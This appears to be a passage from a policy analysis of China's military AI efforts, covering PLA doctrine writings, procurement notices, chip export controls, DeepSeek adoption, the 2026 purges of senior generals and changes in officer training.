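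In these later writings, PLA writers still describe a shortage of data, and they now pay more attention to the "AI literacy" of officers who must choose among options a machine gives them. They propose standard courses and a library of example cases. One group suggests lending military personnel to big civilian construction projects that use AI, to learn to work with it and bring the skill back. Wang and colleagues found no work on making military AI "politically reliable", even though civilian departments regulate what AI may say about the PLA. They suspect that the PLA takes this reliability for granted.

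More surprisingly, they found little on escalation or on AI escaping human control. By contrast, most of the scholars cited in Bresnick's study thought that emerging technologies could harm strategic stability. It is unclear whether Chinese experts stopped worrying.

The samples probably explain much of the difference between the studies' findings. Six of the seven keyword pairs that Bresnick lists join AI or machine learning to deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, so the search was bound to find people who write about these subjects. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on technical journals, and an engineer who writes about formation control has little reason to discuss nuclear war. The PLA Daily article that Morris and Gao describe also appeared during the period the RAND study covers. Wang and colleagues do quote researchers at the National University of Defense Technology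 who warn of an arms race and a lower threshold for military action, though mainly on the part of a "hegemonic country". Wang and colleagues add that PLA researchers may discuss the subject in classified journals or leave it to civilians.

Their study has other limits. Many of the journals don't put full texts online, so the researchers sometimes worked from abstracts. They also couldn't reliably tell which articles were influential, because the articles were too recent for citation counts to mean much.

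### Why adding up scores fails

One scholar in Bresnick's sample writes that combining emerging technologies with advanced weapons gives a "1+1>2" effect. In a December 2024 study for the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, Kevin McCauley found that the PLA has no standard way to measure combat capability, and that common index methods miss the combined effect of integrated systems.

In an invented example of the problem, two air defence forces each have a radar worth 30 points, four missile batteries worth 20 points each and a data link worth 5, so both score 115. In one force the link works, and each battery can shoot down three aircraft because the radar warns it in time. In the other, the batteries' software can't read the radar's messages, and each battery can shoot down only one. If twelve aircraft attack, the first force shoots down all twelve and the second shoots down four,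 despite their equal scores.

Giving a working link more points doesn't fix this, because the link adds two aircraft to the total if the force has one battery and eight if it has four. Let *B* be the number of batteries, and let *L* be 1 if the link works and 0 if it doesn't. The force can shoot down *B* × (1 + 2*L*) aircraft, or *B* + 2*BL*. The 2*BL* term depends on both the batteries and the link, so no fixed score for either can capture it.

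A better index could include terms like this one, but estimating them would first require testing whole forces against a capable opponent. Some of the experts Bresnick read call for roughly this kind of testing, with manufacturers testing each component before anyone tests the combined system. Until the PLA has an agreed testing method, a unit can buy drones and report more new-quality combat capability, and its superiors will struggle to check whether it fights any better.

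### What the wording can show

In a March 2024 article, Hope suggests that military thinking influenced economic policy. Hope points out that the military phrase came first, that the Party's power over the government is growing, and that the two ideas are similar in content, but says the question needs more research.

The military phrase came first, so military thinking could have influenced the economic policy, but the order is weak evidence that it did. Xi or his speechwriters might have used "new quality" in both fields because they liked the expression. Economic officials might also have arrived at their policy for other reasons, such as slowing growth, and chosen the name afterwards. The similar content doesn't show which idea influenced the other, because Hope compares the economic idea with an explanation of the military one from 12 March 2024, six months after Xi introduced the economic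 phrase. That explanation may draw on the economic idea. Better evidence would be a draft of the economic policy that cites military work, or an official who helped to write both.

It is also hard to tell when a phrase was first used. Hope's search of the PLA Daily website found 52 articles with the military term, none from before 2019, but Hope suspects the lack of earlier results reflects the limits of the site's search function.

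In the article from the end of 2025, Hope sees a tension between steady progress in technology and an "apparent regress" in the quality of the people who must use it. The evidence for this decline is mainly corruption investigations and vacant senior posts. These are relevant to whether the leadership trusts its generals and may well disrupt planning, but they don't show that drone operators are less skilled than they were five years ago. The PLA writings on AI literacy support the more modest claim that using the technology requires skills many officers don't yet have.

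Hope also takes the repetition of Xi's formula about the economy and the army as a sign of its importance to the leadership. The formula appeared in identical words in the Central Committee's October 2025 Recommendations, in a commentary by Zhang Youxia and in newspaper articles by PLA scholars. The inference is fair, but the repetitions aren't independent evidence of anything else, including what the individual writers think, since they may have copied the wording because it was safe to do so.

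### A plan for war or the language of politics?

Some analysts doubt that the PLA's main purpose is to fight a war. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, grants that the PLA has a large and impressive collection of weapons but argues that it remains focused on upholding Party rule. On this view, an officer who writes about new-quality combat capability may mostly be showing loyalty. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, disagrees, and observes that outside analysts are similarly divided over why Xi removed senior generals, with some citing military capability and others internal politics.

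These views are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, finds that the demand for loyalty dominates defence policy, but also describes structural reforms meant to make the PLA better at fighting. The Party presumably wants an army that is both loyal and able to win.

The technical papers are the best reason to think that the writing is more than political language, because praising Xi does not require work such as an algorithm for recognising radar jamming. The papers show that PLA researchers are working on the problems the theorists describe, but they do not show that the PLA will buy the results.

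Takagi takes the theorists seriously because German officers worked out the ideas behind their 1940 victory in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive, and won although the French had more and better tanks. But Takagi also recalls the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet, whose school argued in the same decade that bombing cities could win a war by itself. No country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone. A foreign analyst reading both theories in 1925 would have struggled to tell which would work in war, and people reading PLA Daily today face much the same difficulty.

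Secrecy makes it harder to judge the PLA's capabilities from published writing. Morris and Gao report that rules in force since March 2025 restrict what people in China may post online about the military, including pictures and information on troop movements. Official texts will therefore make up more of what foreigners can read, and Wang and colleagues note that the Chinese media rarely cover AI weapons in as much depth as logistics. If the PLA had no working system for faster battlefield decisions, its journals would contain only concepts, but they might look the same if it had such a system and kept it secret.

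## What purchases, equipment and personnel show

The PLA has to tell suppliers what it wants to buy, even if it keeps the finished system secret. It posts many of its procurement notices online, and researchers at CSET have collected thousands of them. The notices are a more practical guide than the essays to what the PLA means by new-quality combat capability, though they rarely show how well anything works.

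### What the PLA asks suppliers to build

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal (RFPs) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. RFPs are public notices that ask suppliers to bid for a product or project. The researchers selected them from a larger set using keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which also translated them. They then read a large share of the notices themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese. They define "AI-related" broadly, including data collection and hardware that might support AI, so the number of notices is not a count of AI systems.

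The study focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, sensing and targeting. Many notices are for decision support, such as software that searches news, social media and business data for signs of coming unrest or helps officers choose targets. One is for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

The PLA wants help finding American submarines, which are harder to detect than its own. In some notices, it requests AI that recognises a vessel from sonar data. In others, it requests supporting data, including records of normal ocean noise, salinity and temperature. The noise records provide a baseline for detecting a submarine, while salinity and temperature change how sound travels through water.

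For space, the PLA asks for software to work out a satellite's orbit, orientation and likely equipment. The researchers are less sure what they have found here, because the notices are short, an "algorithm" may be ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean any object that a camera detects.

The requests for deepfakes are more explicit. One describes a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, for replacing people's faces and generating false scenes. Another is for tools to detect such fakes, and a third is for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, so the PLA isn't thinking only of foreign enemies.

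Most of the budgets are small, many deadlines are only three to six months away, and the researchers found no major weapons systems among the notices. They infer that the PLA is experimenting. A buyer who doesn't know which approach will work can pay several suppliers a little and drop the failures. This explanation fits new software better than it fits the notice for over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones to guard a site. A short deadline there may only mean that suppliers have the goods in stock.

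The collection contains no classified documents, so it probably misses the most important projects and gives too much weight to things civilian firms can make. Probasco and colleagues do not count the notices by task, because many are vague or combine several tasks, so nobody can use the study to rank the PLA's priorities. They also do not cite the notices individually, and the notices are no longer online, so other researchers would have to ask them for the evidence. Above all, a request shows only what a unit wants. A navy that asks for software to find submarines may be close to having it, or may have been failing to build it for years.

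### Who wins the contracts

A contract award is somewhat better evidence than a request, because a supplier has agreed to do the work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two when subsidiaries are counted with their parent organisations.

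Eleven of the fifteen suppliers that won the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defence industry. The state electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92.

Many more private companies appear further down the list. Of the 338 repeat winners, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that do not report state ownership on their websites. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions, but these were mostly small, averaging about $170,000 against $747,000 for state-owned enterprises. Where the notices give values, state-owned enterprises received about 63 percent of the money that went to repeat winners, and nontraditional vendors about 26 percent.

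This gives some support to the Party's hope that the civilian economy will contribute to combat capability. Private firms also won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, almost the same rate as state-owned enterprises. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders, so the rate leaves out firms that ranked lower and those that never bid because they expected to lose.

"Nontraditional" is also a loose label. Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016, is one of the study's best examples of a private firm entering the defence market. It sold its TB-001 drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. But its founder had been deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in the company, so the case could just as well be described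 as state expertise and money working through a private firm.

The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, which is less than 0.1 percent of the PLA's spending in that period if it spends $300 billion a year. The number of awards grew by 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. (McFaul and colleagues put the rise at 16 percent, which doesn't match their figures.) Civilian firms clearly supply the PLA with software, sensors and small drones, but the open notices can't show whether these firms matter much to its larger programmes.

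### Chips and models

The United States has banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China since the autumn of 2022, but PLA units still request them. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 military and government procurement records to trace a network of 374 companies involved in this trade. Universities are another channel. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $30,000 each, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Buyers often hide such chips in large orders for many products.

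In late 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of patents, papers and tenders, and found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the universities had bought the A100s before the US export ban. Patents also describe work done months or years earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the PLA prefers now.

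In software, the PLA has turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and adapt. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 for tools based on these models, and private firms won most of the contracts. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders, and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. These tenders are a very small part of military procurement, since the PLA's website carries around 25,000 notices a day.

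One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds mainly on Huawei chips. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown fellow, told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA relied more on contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this, but it would fit Beijing's pressure on companies to buy domestic technology.

The performance claims deserve more suspicion. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, so either the scenarios were very simple or the comparison means little. PLA researchers cited by the Jamestown Foundation are more cautious, warning that one DeepSeek model is too large for small unmanned platforms and that a more compact one sometimes assigns targets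 too aggressively.

### Would tighter export controls help?

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick argued that the PLA benefits from American chips even when it doesn't buy them, because it uses models that companies such as DeepSeek trained on American-designed hardware. As far as the researchers know, China's best models come from commercial laboratories rather than the government, so slowing those laboratories should slow the PLA.

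Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the PLA doesn't need American chips and can't rely on them for security reasons. But he has a commercial interest in selling the chips, and the procurement notices show that some PLA units want them.

A more serious objection is that some military uses need few chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia chips to train its V3 model, but a few dozen are enough to run a model like that, or to train a small one that recognises ships. Controls are unlikely to keep a few dozen chips from the army of a country with a huge electronics trade. They also can't undo the PLA's past downloads of models. Chinese laboratories can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, which McFaul and Bresnick themselves mention. Each new restriction also gives the PLA another reason to switch to Huawei chips.

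This objection is strong against the claim that controls could stop small military orders. It is weaker for future models, because training a leading model takes far more chips than a university can hide in an order for office equipment. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". The military effect of a delay would depend on the task. Software that drafts plans or translates documents may improve with each new language model, but software that recognises sonar signals probably depends more on good recordings.

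McFaul and Bresnick admit that public notices cannot show how many American chips the PLA uses. They are therefore mostly making a judgement about the future when they conclude that inaction would do far more harm than controls.

In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. But according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using overseas data centres to rent chips they could not import. The rule applies to large-scale computing, where controls have the best chance of working, and will do little about a laboratory that buys sixteen chips. PLA units also rent computing power. In July 2024 one asked for supercomputer time that had to include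 Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips, though McFaul and Bresnick do not say where the machines would be.

### What has appeared in the force

The clearest change in organisation came in April 2024, when the PLA broke up its Strategic Support Force, which it had created in December 2015 to bring together space, cyber and electronic operations. Three new forces took over its work. The Aerospace Force runs satellites and their launch sites, the Cyberspace Force handles cyber, electronic and psychological warfare, and the Information Support Force manages the networks that connect the Central Military Commission to commanders in the field.

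Wirth takes the break-up of the Strategic Support Force as confirmation that it was only ever a transitional structure. The leadership may instead have replaced it because its performance was disappointing, and the reorganisation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the network that PLA theorists consider decisive now has its own force, directly under the CMC.

Much of the new equipment appeared in Beijing on 3 September 2025, at the parade for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. The PLA displayed stealthy combat drones, large unmanned submarines, unmanned ground vehicles and laser weapons. Officials said that everything on display was in active service, but that could mean anything from a few trial aircraft to several full brigades. The drones went past on trucks, so analysts could study their size and shape but could not learn how far they fly,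 how they cope with jamming or how much they do without an operator.

In November 2025 the air force released a film of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft, the combination that Long and colleagues later used as their example of integration. The film is better evidence than a parade because it shows the drone flying near the aircraft it is meant to work with. It doesn't show who controlled the drone. The fighter's pilot may have given it orders, or an operator on the ground may have flown it along a planned route.

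State media have also reported mixed manned and unmanned teams in the 82nd Group Army, which belongs to the command that defends Beijing. If the reports are accurate, soldiers have begun to practise with the equipment, something a parade cannot show. But the PLA has thirteen group armies, each with 50,000 to 60,000 soldiers, and state media have an incentive to film the most advanced units. It would be more informative to know whether ordinary brigades train the same way, and how well their drones work when an opponent jams them.

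Foreign observation avoids some of these problems. The Rocket Force has flown the TB-001 on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan, where other militaries can track it. These flights are good evidence that the PLA uses the drone in regular operations, but they do not show how well it would survive against air defences.

Wirth reviewed around 250 Chinese-language sources on exercises and found that training had become more realistic, with night operations, bad weather and an active opposing force. Most full-scale exercises still focused on coordination within a single service. The stealth drone and its escorts all belong to the air force, so that formation would also involve only one service.

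### The purges

While the PLA was acquiring this equipment, Xi removed most of the generals responsible for overseeing it. CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reports that the authorities announced investigations in January 2026 into Zhang Youxia, the CMC's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff, and removed Zhang from the commission in August. On 21 September the Politburo approved reports on both cases. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that the two men had formed cliques, been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. The Party expelled them and sent their cases to military prosecutors.

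In late October the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including both men, according to *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026). It also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he is now the CMC's only member apart from Xi. The commission was designed for six officers and a civilian chairman. Zhang, the only officer left, also has a post enforcing military discipline.

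The gaps extend below the commission. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) cites observers who thought in August 2026 that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but that acting or unconfirmed officers filled many other senior posts. The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) describes how outsiders had to identify the new heads of the theatre commands, which would run a war in each region, from insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing.

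Liu's removal matters particularly here because he headed the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, organises joint training and assesses combat capability. The PLA lacks a standard way to measure that capability.

The official statement on the two men claims that the fight against corruption has made the military more cohesive and effective. That could prove partly true, since officers who paid for their promotions may not have been good commanders. For now, Morris and colleagues are right to stress the loss of operational experience.

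The purges have not stopped routine operations, however. In October 2026 the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* and its escorts sailed past Okinawa into the Pacific and then, as far as outside trackers can tell, most of the way around the Philippines. Crews can evidently keep up a demanding schedule without a full CMC, but a war over Taiwan would require far more decisions from top leaders.

### Party control and delegated command

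Wirth argues that the problem goes deeper than vacant posts. He reads PLA doctrine as calling for mission command, but says the Party's methods teach officers to avoid responsibility. Xi has the final say on all major decisions. Political commissars and Party committees are present throughout the force, and commanders are supposed to decide collectively with them even in combat. Political study takes up 20 to 40 percent of working hours, depending on the post. An officer who makes a bold decision risks punishment if it goes wrong, so officers pass decisions to their superiors.

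This would undo much of what intelligentized warfare is supposed to achieve, because a committee meeting could use up all the time the software saves. Some of Wirth's evidence is indirect, since he reads frequent calls for officers to be "scientific" and "rational" as veiled criticism of how they behave. But the structure of commissars and committees is documented, and officers have had new reasons for caution since the purges of 2026, which came after he finished his study.

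Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it distrusts its officers. A system that recommends the same course of action to everyone might help a weak commander, and it would let superiors check whether the commander had followed the recommendation. But an officer afraid of blame may accept a bad recommendation because that is safer than overruling the software. The software would then weaken the human judgement that PLA Daily's writers say they want to keep.

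### Training people to use the equipment

The PLA is changing its training despite the purges. Morris and colleagues report that in October 2026 the defence ministry announced a reorganisation of military education that included colleges for unmanned and intelligent engineering. The following month *全军军士院校崭新亮相* (Tan, Ding and Jin 2026), a PLA Daily article on the PLA's colleges for non-commissioned officers, reported that the navy's college had added several specialities in operating "new-quality equipment" and set up experimental classes in fields such as underwater warfare and ship communications.

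Some of the new training covers the routine work of setting up drones. China Military Online's *PLA Air Force Engineering University Conducts Graduation Assessment* (2026) describes an examination in which that year's graduates in unmanned equipment engineering had to move a drone system to a new site, take it apart, reassemble it and deploy its ground equipment. Units need people with these skills before they can use drones in large numbers, so the examination suggests that the PLA wants drones for more than parades.

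The National Defence University has also added a programme on joint operations for staff officers, and other institutions now offer such training down to battalion level. Wirth nevertheless expects that the PLA will not achieve integrated joint operations until it has a new generation of commanders who have worked outside their own service and have experience of large exercises. A theatre commander needs decades of postings, compared with a few years of college for a drone technician, and the purges have removed many of the officers who had progressed furthest.
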